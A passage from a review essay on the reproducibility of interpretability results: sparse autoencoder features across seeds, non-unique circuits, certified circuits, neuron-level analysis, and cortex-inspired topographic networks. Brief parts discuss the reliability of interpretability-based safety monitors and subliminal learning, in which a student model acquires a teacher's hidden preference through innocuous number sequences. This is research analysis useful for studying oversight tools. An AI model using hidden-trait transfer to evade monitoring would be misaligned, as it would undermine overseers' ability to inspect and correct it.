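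The timing doesn't match, though. A stroke around birth happens before language areas have specialized, while Lo and colleagues damaged a model that had finished learning, then retrained it on the original data. That is more like an adult stroke followed by unusually thorough rehabilitation. Disabling a part while the network is first being trained is closer to early injury. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) did this in a small transformer by fixing one head's attention throughout training so that it carried no useful information. The network learned the task with the other heads in the same layer.

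A network does not always recover fully from early damage. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) found that if a network's input was degraded early in training, no amount of later training on good input fully made up for it. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found similar critical periods in much simpler networks, where they depended on the network's depth and on competition between pathways. Critical periods therefore don't require the biochemical changes of an ageing brain, although those changes may contribute to them in animals.

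## How much of the reported structure comes from the measuring method

In studies of injured cortex, winner-takes-all maps sometimes showed a takeover that had not happened. Tools for analysing neural networks can mislead in a similar way. Many also rely on random choices, so two researchers studying the same network may report different parts.

An analysis makes a network legible only if people can use the description it produces, for example to predict what the network will do, and a second analysis of the same network produces much the same description. A printout of all 124 million weights of GPT-2 small meets only the second condition, since it is perfectly reproducible but nobody can use it. If an analysis instead produces a set of labelled parts that is easy to use but changes whenever someone reruns the tool, some of that set must come from the tool.

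To test reproducibility, researchers change the analysis tool's random seed (the method seed) and keep the network's weights fixed. If they also change the network's seed, a difference in the results could come from either the tool or the network.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are among the most widely used of these tools. Researchers turned to them because single neurons often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. An SAE takes the activity h at one place in the network, a list of d numbers, and rewrites it in two steps:

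z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The list z has one entry per feature, and usually many more entries than h. The function σ sets most of them to zero, and the common TopK version keeps only the k largest. Training adjusts the weights to bring ĥ as close to h as possible. Each feature then has a direction (its column of W_dec), and the SAE represents any activity pattern as a sum of a few of these directions. To find out what a feature responds to, researchers collect texts that activate it and usually have a language model write a short explanation.

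The features come in no particular order, so comparing two SAEs starts with pairing their features. The usual measure is the cosine similarity between two directions u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The similarity score is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose feature A1 has a similarity of 0.9 to B1 and 0.8 to B2, while A2 has 0.85 to B1 and 0.1 to B2. Pairing A1 with B1, its closest match, would leave A2 with B2, for a total of 1.0. The algorithm instead pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65.

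Researchers usually count a pair as a match if its similarity is at least 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. This is far above what random directions would typically give, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions they are almost perpendicular. In 512 dimensions, their average similarity, ignoring the sign, is about 0.035.

### Two SAEs trained on the same network

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed. They counted a feature as shared only if it matched the same feature in the other SAE on both encoder and decoder weights, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs trained on one layer of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with much larger dictionaries of 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared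 30%.

Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Many of these unshared features were still easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature matched to it in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. A single SAE therefore misses features that another would have found, and Paulo and Belrose conclude that its features are a useful way of dividing up the activity, not a list of what the network really uses.

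Agreement depends heavily on the size of the dictionary. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that when an SAE with just 15 features was retrained with five seeds, 93.3% of features matched on average. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, varied the dictionary size within one model, a Google network that turns texts into vectors. Where the studies gave no count, the last column below is calculated from the reported percentages.

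| Study | Features in the dictionary | Share matched | Number matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | 15 | 93.3% | 14 |
| Peng and colleagues | 512 | 91.8% | 470 |
| Peng and colleagues | 4,096 | 87.0% | 3,564 |
| Peng and colleagues | 32,768 | 54.5% | 17,856 |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia | 32,768 | 42% | About 13,800 |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama | 131,000 | 30% | About 39,000 |

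As dictionaries widen, the share of matched features falls, but their number generally rises. Wider dictionaries seem to add features that also appear with other seeds, along with a growing number that don't. The rows are only roughly comparable, because the two studies with the smaller dictionaries did not require encoder and decoder to agree. Width may not explain the whole drop from 87.0% to 54.5%, because Peng and colleagues also doubled k for their widest dictionary in this test, and Paulo and Belrose had found that a larger k lowers agreement.

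Peng and colleagues have a theory that predicts this pattern. They assume that a model builds its activity from a fixed set of "atomic" features, only a few of which are active for any one text. A dictionary with room for m features then does best by learning the most common ones. They prove that it recovers feature i if

p_i ≥ C × T(m),

where p_i is how often the feature is active, T(m) is the combined frequency of all the features beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. Common features should therefore appear in every sufficiently large dictionary, and disagreement should be concentrated among the rare ones. As the theory predicts, about 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,072 features.

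A result can also be stable when the features behind it vary. *PhysSAE* (2026) varied the network seed and the SAE seed separately, using networks that solve equations from physics. SAEs trained on the same network learned quite different features, with a mean similarity of about 0.35 after matching. But the causal effects were localized to about the same degree across network seeds. Someone who compared only the features across networks might have mistaken differences between the SAEs for differences between the networks.

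### What the unstable features do

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues examined the features that fail to reappear. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature of one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average a feature reappeared in about 75% of them, but most features reappeared in either nearly all the SAEs or almost none. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

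The unstable features carried little of the signal. They were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable features. To compensate, the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, but this still harmed the SAE's reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions much less. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9% of the automatically written explanations for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" occurred in 4.1% and 32.0%. Unstable features thus tend to respond to fragments of spelling and punctuation, and stable ones more often to meaning or grammar.

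These measures average over ordinary text, so a feature that matters only in rare situations would look unimportant too. The situations a safety monitor has to recognize are often rare.

The unstable features weren't just noise. Suppose one SAE has features pointing along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has features pointing along (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) and (⅔, −⅓, ⅔). The highest similarity between a feature of one and a feature of the other is 0.67, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7. But both sets span the same three-dimensional space, so the two SAEs represent the same region using different axes.

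Gerasimov and colleagues found something like this in GPT-2. The unstable features of one SAE lay in a smaller subspace than the stable ones, and that subspace also captured the unstable features of other SAEs well. But by their measure it had about 60% as many dimensions as the whole space, so two such subspaces would overlap considerably even by chance. The result makes it likely that SAEs trained from different seeds often use different axes for shared structure, but not that this explains every unstable feature.

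### Attempts at a cure

If SAEs trained from different seeds differ mainly in some of their features, one remedy is to keep only the features they share. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the model's activity almost as well as a standard SAE. The method is effective but requires training several SAEs to produce one.

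Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, changed how training works. A standard encoder estimates z in a single pass, and its estimate is usually not the best one for the current dictionary. They suspected that these errors push dictionaries apart during training. Their method, ConSDL, drops the encoder and searches separately for each activity pattern h for the non-negative z that minimizes

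½ |h − W_dec z − b_dec|² + λ × (sum of the entries of z).

The term with λ keeps most entries at zero. ConSDL then recalculates the nonzero entries without that term, updates the directions, and repeats these steps. Another penalty keeps features that are active together from pointing in nearly the same direction.

Across two image networks and two language models, features from different ConSDL runs had an average similarity of 0.84 after matching. That is 17.6% higher than the average of six kinds of sparse autoencoder, but only 1.9% higher than the best of them. The gain was larger when comparing the matched features' activations, which agreed 35.9% more closely than the average and 13.3% more closely than the best. ConSDL takes more computing power, and the largest language model in the study had only 160 million parameters.

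*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) tests a simpler idea, penalizing large weights in the SAE, on a Pythia model with 70 million parameters. Among features still in use after training, the share found with all three seeds rose from less than 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also switched off about 90% of the dictionary, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 features in the configuration where they were counted. On these figures, the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to about 600, so the improvement is much smaller than it looks from the percentages. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from a more suitable dictionary size, but they did not test whether an ordinary SAE with 1,700 features would do as well.

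Another approach decomposes a network's weights instead of its activity patterns. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split each weight matrix of a small language model into a sum of very simple matrices. Training looks for pieces such that any given input needs only a few, and the rest can be removed in any combination, including combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible. Despite these strict requirements, the pieces were less consistent across method seeds than the features of transcoders (SAE-like tools that imitate a layer's computation) when each transcoder was trained on its own layer. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct decomposition.

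### Several circuits for one behaviour

The same problem is more severe for circuits, because even an exhaustive search with no random choices can find more than one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using a network small enough to check completely. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested every possible circuit by removing the rest of the network, and 85 circuits performed the task perfectly.

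They then asked what the neurons in each circuit were computing. XOR can be computed with several formulas, such as "either input, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". For each perfect circuit, the researchers listed every consistent way to read its neurons as logic gates, finding 536 on average and about 45,500 in all. They also took two candidate formulas and searched the network for places where each could be implemented. They found 159 places that passed every intervention test, with at least one for each formula.

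These totals overstate the disagreement because the test did not require circuits to be minimal, and a working circuit will often still work with an idle neuron added. But Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out either. Increasing the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Language models use the same parts for a very large number of tasks, so they may allow fewer explanations than a network trained on XOR alone, but nobody can enumerate their circuits to check.

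In language models, researchers can instead repeat the search for a circuit and see how much the result changes. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) did this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, using EAP-IG, a fast method that estimates from gradients how much each connection matters. They drew 100 random samples from their prompts, with replacement, and ran the search on each. The average Jaccard overlap between two of the resulting circuits was 0.56, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. With newly generated prompts of the same kind, the overlap was 0.79. The second figure may be more relevant in practice, because sampling with replacement repeats some prompts and omits others, so each search uses fewer distinct prompts.

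Some of this variation comes from the network. Even when Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of each connection in GPT-2 small exactly, the effect varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. Estimates from EAP, the simpler predecessor of EAP-IG, varied by more than their average size. Connections are then kept or dropped based on their scores, so small differences in score can change which ones are kept.

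Changing the settings sometimes produced almost unrelated circuits. In a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama, two settings gave circuits for the Mary-and-John task with an overlap of 0.07. But circuits for this task contained only 3 to 12 connections, and most disagreed with the full model on about 70% of the prompts. Circuits that fail to reproduce the behaviour needn't have much in common, so the low overlap is better evidence against those settings than against the existence of a mechanism. Unstable results could come from either of two problems that Méloux and colleagues distinguish. If several circuits fit equally well, no amount of data is enough to choose between them, whereas noise can shrink with more data or better estimates.

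### Different circuits, same mechanism

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) is partly a reply to this pessimism. The researchers accept that repeated searches find different circuits, but ask whether the differences mean anything. The models' task was to continue a repeated sequence of random words. The researchers ran the ACDC search separately on common and rare words, three times for each of five conditions, in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

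The models did not appear to handle common and rare words separately, even though the circuits found for them looked different. Connections found only with rare words helped just as much with common ones, and the reverse. In the four larger models, a core of connections that appeared in most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activity between common and rare words made no reliable difference. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two separate rules that relied on different parts, and the tests detected it.

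They also found that earlier studies might have missed this because many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of its components, including connections the search had discarded. This raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so quite different circuits could all seem nearly perfect.

The result makes different circuits weaker evidence of different mechanisms, and it suggests repeating the search and keeping what appears in most runs. It doesn't refute the XOR study. Makou and colleagues themselves conclude that a search picks one of many interchangeable circuits. Their tests also examined connections between whole components, so they could have missed differences in which features those connections carry.

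### Certified circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turned the idea of voting into a guarantee. They start with a fixed network, a set of example inputs, and any method for finding circuits:

1. Delete each example at random with probability p, and run the search on what is left.
2. Repeat this many times, and record how often each component makes it into the circuit.
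3. Include a component if its share of the votes is above a threshold τ, exclude it if the share is below 1 − τ, and otherwise make no decision.

With high confidence, no decision to include or exclude a component would change if someone added, removed or replaced up to r examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

If each run deletes 90% of the examples and τ is 0.95, then r is 5. The guarantee covers every possible set of five edits, and there are too many of these sets to test individually.

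The undecided components are mostly dispensable. When Anani and colleagues searched GPT-2 small with EAP-IG, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate. In image networks, certified circuits were also up to 56% more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. A circuit that depends less on the particular examples seems to capture more of the general behaviour.

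The procedure repeats the analysis on a single trained network, so its guarantee doesn't cover a retrained one, which could have a different circuit with an equally good certificate. The certificates that He and colleagues issued for circuit size have the same limit. The guarantee also doesn't cover a different search method, because any consistent bias in the original method would affect every vote.

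### Back to single neurons

Neurons don't depend on the random seed of the analysis method. They are fixed once training ends, so a second analysis of the same network will at least start from the same parts. Researchers had turned away from neurons because they seemed to lack a description that people can use, which legibility also requires.

Recent evidence suggests that individual neurons are easier to understand than earlier work implied. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that most neurons are understandable. He estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. This makes the standard easier to meet, because a neuron could do one job when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative, and still qualify. Anthropic's *Returning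 to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

If these results hold for other models, analysts could often work without a learned dictionary, which would remove a large source of disagreement. They would still have to decide what each neuron does, and two analysts might reach different answers. A catalogue of one network's neurons also would not apply to a retrained network, since few neurons in GPT-2 small had a close match in another training run.

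According to Lindsey's December 2026 update, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved its focus from fully explaining networks to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. The team had found it difficult to fully explain a model's mechanisms, but was making better progress on translating internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors in production that build on such translation tools, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

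This puts usefulness ahead of completeness, which seems reasonable for a monitor, but the results still need to be reproducible. A translator trained on data also has a method seed. If two translators trained with different seeds produced different descriptions of the same activity, someone would have to decide which description to trust.

### Whether consistency is evidence of truth

Researchers can't check an SAE of a real model against the correct answer, so they often use consistency between runs as a substitute. Choi and colleagues tested this on artificial data generated from a known dictionary. Methods whose runs agreed also tended to recover the true directions (a correlation of 0.90) and activations (0.99). But the data were built as sparse sums of fixed directions, the form these methods assume. If real activity has another form, different runs could agree on a wrong description.

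The same study shows that a higher consistency score can come with a worse dictionary, even on real activity. On one image network, removing ConSDL's penalty on similar directions raised its consistency score from 0.78 to 0.85, but also raised the number of duplicates in the dictionary from one to 5,564.

Two methods can also each be fairly consistent and still disagree with each other. On that image network, a standard SAE had a single feature for beer bottles, while ConSDL had five features close to it, such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in a glass. Both descriptions could be right at different levels of detail, in which case it makes little sense to ask which list is the true one.

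Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, passes every test of this kind because it makes no random choices and so gives the same answer each time on the same data. Peng and colleagues therefore compared dictionaries trained on different collections of text. SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their features, whereas principal components matched in at most 15% of cases and typically in about 1%.

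Such agreement is better evidence than agreement between seeds because it holds across a larger change. Peng and colleagues went further and compared SAEs from two models built by different companies. About 11,000 of the 131,072 features in each had activations that correlated at 0.7 or more. These features probably reflect something in the texts or in both models, not just chance in one run. But they make up only about 8% of the dictionary, and all were found with the same kind of tool. The evidence supports a common core of features, but not yet the stronger claim that all of a model's activity is built from atoms.

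A match in direction also doesn't show that two features do the same thing. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes ablating each member of a matched pair and comparing the effects on the network's output. In the image network DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed this test was higher in layer 11 than in layer 6. When two analyses agree about what an intervention will do, researchers can check that prediction by intervening on the network, but they can't check labels this way.

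Some claims require more consistency than others. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation can be useful without being unique if it predicts behaviour or lets people control it. A monitor that reads one feature can meet that standard if it works on new cases, regardless of what other SAEs would have found. Some researchers had hoped for more, such as listing all of a model's features to verify that it will never lie. But when two SAEs of the same network share only 30% of their features, neither list can be complete.

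## Whether the inference from cortex to networks holds

Even a perfectly reproducible tool describes only the network it analyses. To predict what a retrained network will contain, researchers need a reason to expect training to produce the same parts again. The cortex develops afresh in every individual, so it seems a good place to look for such a reason, but people can use it to argue for opposite conclusions.

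### Two opposed arguments

The hopeful argument runs:

1. The cortex starts as a nearly uniform sheet.
2. It ends with the same areas in the same places in almost everyone.
3. General learning pressures cause this agreement.
4. Artificial networks learn under the same pressures.
5. Therefore a retrained network will develop the same specialized parts, and researchers will be able to find them.

The doubtful argument is shorter:

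1. Brain functions move when circumstances change, for example after an injury.
2. Therefore function is not tied to place.
3. Therefore a map of one network's circuits will not carry over to another network.

Each conclusion is partly true, but neither argument establishes it.

### Problems with the hopeful argument

Molecular gradients already mark position in the early cortex, even though it may look nearly uniform. An untrained network has nothing like this within a layer.

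Large regions such as V1 end up in the same places, but the language areas do so less consistently. At a finer scale, only statistical properties such as the density of pinwheels agree. Circuit claims usually concern a few attention heads, and it isn't obvious whether a head corresponds better to a whole area or to something much smaller.

The weakest premise is that general learning pressures cause the agreement. Opossums without eyes still developed V1 in its usual place. The text area is the best case for the premise, but learning mainly explains why that area exists. The earlier maps of the visual field explain much of its location.

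Networks learn under some of the same pressures as cortex, but not all. Even if they shared every pressure, the conclusion would still require both that a specialized part recurs and that it can be found. A search that relies on the part's old location would miss it if the part had moved, and an unreliable search method might miss it even if it hadn't.

### Problems with the doubtful argument

Functions in adult brains move less than the doubtful argument requires. People who had lost an arm still had brain maps of their missing fingers decades later. The clearest cases of a function moving follow injuries early in life, and even then it usually moves to tissue that already had a related role.

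A function can have a predictable place in the brain even if it could easily move elsewhere. For example, language can develop in the right hemisphere after a stroke around birth, yet in most healthy adults it is mainly on the left.

The last step also changes the comparison. An injury changes the circumstances of one brain, whereas retraining with a new seed builds a second network under almost the same circumstances. The closest counterpart to the retrained network is another healthy person's brain, whose areas lie in about the same places. If that comparison were reliable, it would suggest that the map carries over to the retrained network.

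A map that lists heads by number will fail to carry over from one version of a model to another, but only because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, a reason unrelated to brain injury. A map that gives only each head's approximate layer can do better, since the heads that mattered for the Mary-and-John task were in similar layers in all five Stanford versions of GPT-2 small.

### Which causes the two systems share

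Critics of the idea that the cortex is a universal learning machine have raised an objection that bears on both arguments. When someone retrains a network from a new random start, its hidden units specialize differently, because units within a layer are interchangeable. If the cortex were equally general-purpose, functions should be in different places in different people. Instead, their locations are very consistent across people, even down to the hemisphere, although the two hemispheres look much alike.

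A defender of the idea can reply that places in the cortex are not interchangeable. Each is a different distance from the senses and from other areas, so V1 may become visual simply because signals from the eyes arrive there. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) draw a similar contrast in *Seeing is Believing*. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what an ordinary network computes, whereas in a brain a longer axon takes up space, uses energy and delays the signal.

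The objection is therefore right about the difference, but the difference may have causes other than learning, so it doesn't show that brains and networks learn in unrelated ways. The table lists six possible causes.

| Cause | Does an ordinary transformer have it? | Does it explain why functions recur? | Does it explain why places recur? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wiring length | No | Not needed | Partly: it influences which functions are neighbours |
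| Energy cost | Not for activity, though training often penalizes large weights | May help, but not needed | No |
| Common genome | No, unless runs share their starting weights | Partly | Yes, in cortex |
| Fixed sensory inputs | Partly: the tokens are fixed, but they have no location within a layer | Yes, together with the task | Yes in cortex, but at most the rough layer in a transformer |
| Task structure | Yes | Yes | Only the rough order of steps |
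| Limited capacity | Yes, in varying amounts | Helps explain why functions separate | No |

**Wiring length.** A connection in a transformer has no length, so linking distant units is no harder than linking neighbours. In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues tested the effect of penalizing long connections. They trained recurrent networks with 400 hidden neurons, arranged in a 20 × 20 grid, on 20 tasks modelled on animal experiments. With only an ordinary penalty on large weights, groups of neurons specialized in different subtasks, but each group's members were scattered across the grid. When the researchers also penalized distance, the groups gathered into patches. Specialization in these networks therefore did not require the distance penalty, although the patches did.

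**Energy use.** The brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy, and it can save some by activating only a few neurons for each task. But Han and colleagues argue from their language models that specialization doesn't require this incentive. The nearest equivalent in many transformers is weight decay, which shrinks weights. Bali and colleagues found that it made heads more repeatable in their deeper models, and that layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to have less stable heads. Penalizing large weights may therefore steer different runs towards similar solutions. But the penalty is the same for every head in a layer, so it can't tie a function to a particular head number.

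Starting weights are the closest thing to a genome that two training runs can share. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) separated the effect of shared starting weights from that of shared data order. They fine-tuned a "teacher" model to prefer a certain animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on those numbers. Students can pick up the preference even though the numbers never mention animals. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control student, for Pythia models with 160 million parameters.

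| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Shared starting weights helped a great deal, but even students that shared neither starting weights nor training text with their teacher sometimes acquired the preference. In a second model family, OLMo, sharing the training text helped slightly more than sharing the starting weights. These results show how easily a trait passes between two networks, which probably depends on how similar the networks are internally. They don't show whether the networks' circuits are in the same places. Starting weights are also an imperfect stand-in for a genome, because they set every connection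 at random instead of following a common plan.

Signals from the eyes reach the cortex at a fixed place, but a transformer's inputs are fixed in a weaker sense. A given token always has the same embedding, but every head in the first layer can read all of it. No head is closer to the input than the others in its layer.

Task structure is the strongest shared cause. Networks trained on the same text have to solve the same problems, and some steps must come before others. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared Pythia runs that differed only in starting weights. The kinds of text that contributed most and least to training changed at similar stages in each run. Changing only the order of the data seemed to make slightly more difference than changing the starting weights. The similar timing across runs fits Trott's finding that previous-token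 heads form on a similar schedule but in varying layers.

A network with unlimited capacity would gain little from dividing it carefully, which fits Béna and Goodman's results with scarce resources. But scarcity can't determine which unit does what, and a larger successor model may divide the work differently because it has more capacity.

The causes that transformers share with the cortex mainly explain why the same functions recur, while the causes that transformers lack mainly explain why those functions recur in the same places. This supports a narrower version of the hopeful argument, that networks learning similar tasks with limited capacity will tend to develop similar functions. Researchers can look for these functions by testing what each part of a network does.

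### What a wiring cost can determine

If this division is right, giving a network a spatial layout and a wiring cost should change where its functions are more than which functions it has. An invented example shows how much a wiring cost could determine. Three groups of units, for faces, bodies and scenes, occupy positions 1, 2 and 3 on a line. The connection strengths are 3 between faces and bodies, 2 between bodies and scenes, and 1 between faces and scenes. The cost of each connection is its strength multiplied by its length. In the last column, an input at position 0 also connects to the face group with a strength of 1.

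| Order from left to right | Cost without the input | Cost with the input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faces, bodies, scenes | 7 | 8 |
| Scenes, bodies, faces | 7 | 10 |
| Bodies, faces, scenes | 8 | 10 |
| Scenes, faces, bodies | 8 | 10 |
| Faces, scenes, bodies | 9 | 10 |
| Bodies, scenes, faces | 9 | 12 |

Without the input, the two orders that need the least wiring are mirror images. Both put bodies in the middle, but whether faces are on the left or the right is random. Minimizing wiring thus determines which groups are neighbours, but fixing their positions requires a landmark, here the input. On a square grid, the ambiguity is greater because rotating and reflecting a layout gives eight versions with the same internal distances.

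### Networks with a spatial layout

The Interactive Topographic Network (ITN) models the inferotemporal cortex, the part of the visual system that contains the face areas. A standard image network processes each picture first, then passes the result to three model areas, each with units on a 32 × 32 grid. Training minimizes the recognition error plus a penalty that grows with the square of each connection's length. The trained model recognized 86.4% of faces, 81.8% of objects and 65.9% of scenes, and had clusters of units selective for each category.

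These clusters formed only when the wiring penalty was combined with restrictions borrowed from biology, above all that connections between areas could only excite other units. Raising the penalty tenfold reduced the wiring cost by roughly a factor of ten and barely changed accuracy. Removing the 20% of units around one cluster harmed recognition most in that cluster's domain, but it also harmed the other two domains, so the model was specialized but not strictly modular.

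The ITN's developers did not settle why such areas form in the same places in different individuals. They suspected that connections with regions outside the model cause this, including the visual-field maps earlier in the pathway and the language areas later in it. In the invented example, these connections would correspond to the input at position 0.

*Seeing is Believing* introduced the method used in *Growing Brains*, brain-inspired modular training. It places neurons in space and, leaving aside a small extra term, minimizes

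prediction error + λ × (sum of length × |weight| over all connections),

where λ sets how much wiring matters. From time to time, it also swaps two neurons in a layer if that shortens the wiring, which affects only the layout.

Accuracy stayed at 100% on three small classification and arithmetic tasks and fell from 98.5% to 98.0% on handwritten digits. On four tasks that required exact numerical answers, the error grew by factors of about 1.3 to 11, though it remained small. These were toy problems that mostly ran in minutes on a laptop processor, so the effects on accuracy and error may differ in a large model.

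Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, applied a related idea to a language model similar to GPT-2 small. They put the 784 output units of each attention and neuron layer on a 28 × 28 grid and added this penalty for each layer:

spatial penalty = ½ × [1 − corr(r, d)].

Here r lists how strongly the activities of each pair of units correlate, and d lists the inverse of the distance between them. The penalty is lowest when nearby units have more similar activity than distant ones. This rewards smoothness as a substitute for short wiring, because the connections themselves still have no length.

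| Measure | TopoLM | Same design without the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction error on new text (lower is better) | 3.075 | 2.966 |
| Grammar tests (BLiMP) | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Language tasks after fine-tuning (GLUE) | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Match with brain recordings | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Clustering of preferences for verbs or nouns | 0.48 | 0.11 |

Rathi and colleagues describe the loss in performance as virtually nil, which seems generous. TopoLM's higher prediction error means it gave the correct next token about 10% less probability on average, and it lost five points on grammar. But it gained three points after fine-tuning, so the penalty clearly didn't severely impair it.

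Measurement can also exaggerate how clustered the activity is. Blurring the activity to imitate fMRI raised TopoLM's clustering score from 0.48 to 0.81, but it also raised the ordinary model's from 0.11 to 0.60. Real fMRI data from people scored 0.96. Some of the smoothness in brain scans may therefore come from the scanner, though blurring alone did not bring the ordinary model's score up to the brain's.

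*Topoformer* (2025) reports spatial organization in another language model, which restricts connections to nearby units instead of penalizing differences between neighbours.

Developers may not need to train such a model from scratch. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an existing 3-billion-parameter model that handles images, sound and text. They arranged units from all its layers on one continuous sheet and rewarded spatial smoothness. The model scored 43.8% on a test that combines the three kinds of input, compared with 43.7% after the same fine-tuning without the spatial reward.

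The model's clusters also affected what it could recognize. When the researchers suppressed the 10% of units in the vision part that were most selective for faces, the model almost entirely lost the ability to identify faces but still recognized most bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing the units for those other categories had little effect on face identification. However, the researchers chose the broad layout themselves, putting the sheets for vision and hearing side by side and the one for language above them. The model also started from pretrained weights, so it isn't evidence of what training from scratch would produce.

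### Whether the layout repeats

TopoLM can't answer this question either, because Rathi and colleagues trained only one topographic model and one comparison model. The best evidence comes from smaller networks, most of which process images.

Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, trained ten networks that differed only in seed. Each unit received input from one small part of the image, so the grid of units lined up with the image, and training encouraged neighbouring units to have similar weights. In every network, units near the centre of the first layer's grid detected more varied orientations than those near the edge. Nothing in the design favoured the centre. Lu and colleagues suggest that the networks learned more varied features there because the middle of a photograph usually contains the most useful information.

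The networks also relied more on the varied regions. Removing half of the units in those regions reduced accuracy to 58% of its original level, compared with 91% for removing half of the units in the more uniform regions. Fixed inputs were not enough to produce this layout, because two control networks with the same local inputs but no reward for similar neighbours developed neither smooth maps nor category clusters.

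The input defines where the centre is, so it is not surprising that its position was the same in every run. The positions of the clusters for faces, places and tools are a harder test. Lu and colleagues found such clusters consistently, but their main analyses didn't measure whether the clusters had the same positions in all ten networks.

*Modeling Category-Selective Cortical Regions with Topographic Variational Autoencoders* (2021) compared another image model across four random initializations. The clusters' sizes and relative positions were roughly consistent, and the face and body clusters were always adjacent. The invented example predicts this for strongly connected groups. However, there were only four runs, and the comparison was by eye.

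The toy networks in *Seeing is Believing* were less regular. One that learned to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 59 had three parallel modules. Removing any one of them lowered accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. The arrangement of modules varied considerably across random seeds, but the number of modules was usually odd, and a small pattern recurred in which three neurons in one layer fed a single neuron in the next.

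Liu and colleagues also reused the same starting weights with a little random noise added. Even noise with a standard deviation of one millionth noticeably changed the connections between the second layer and the output, but the modules stayed in mostly the same positions, which they did not do when the networks started from new random weights. A common genome might preserve much of the cortex's layout in a similar way.

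These results partly support the defender's reply to the universal-learning objection. Distances make locations unequal, and they seem to lead the same specializations to form next to each other across runs. For those specializations to form in the same locations each time, a network also needs something that marks a location in every run. AlKhamissi and colleagues suspect that a lack of such anatomical markers explains some of the remaining differences between their model's visual maps and the brain's, such as the model's lack of clear pinwheels.

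A direct test would be to train a language model like TopoLM from several seeds, with and without landmarks, which could be a few units whose inputs the researchers fix in advance. If smoothness alone determines where clusters form, they should form in the same places across seeds in both conditions. If landmarks are also necessary, the places should match only when landmarks are present. Without landmarks, a cluster would at most have the same neighbours across seeds.
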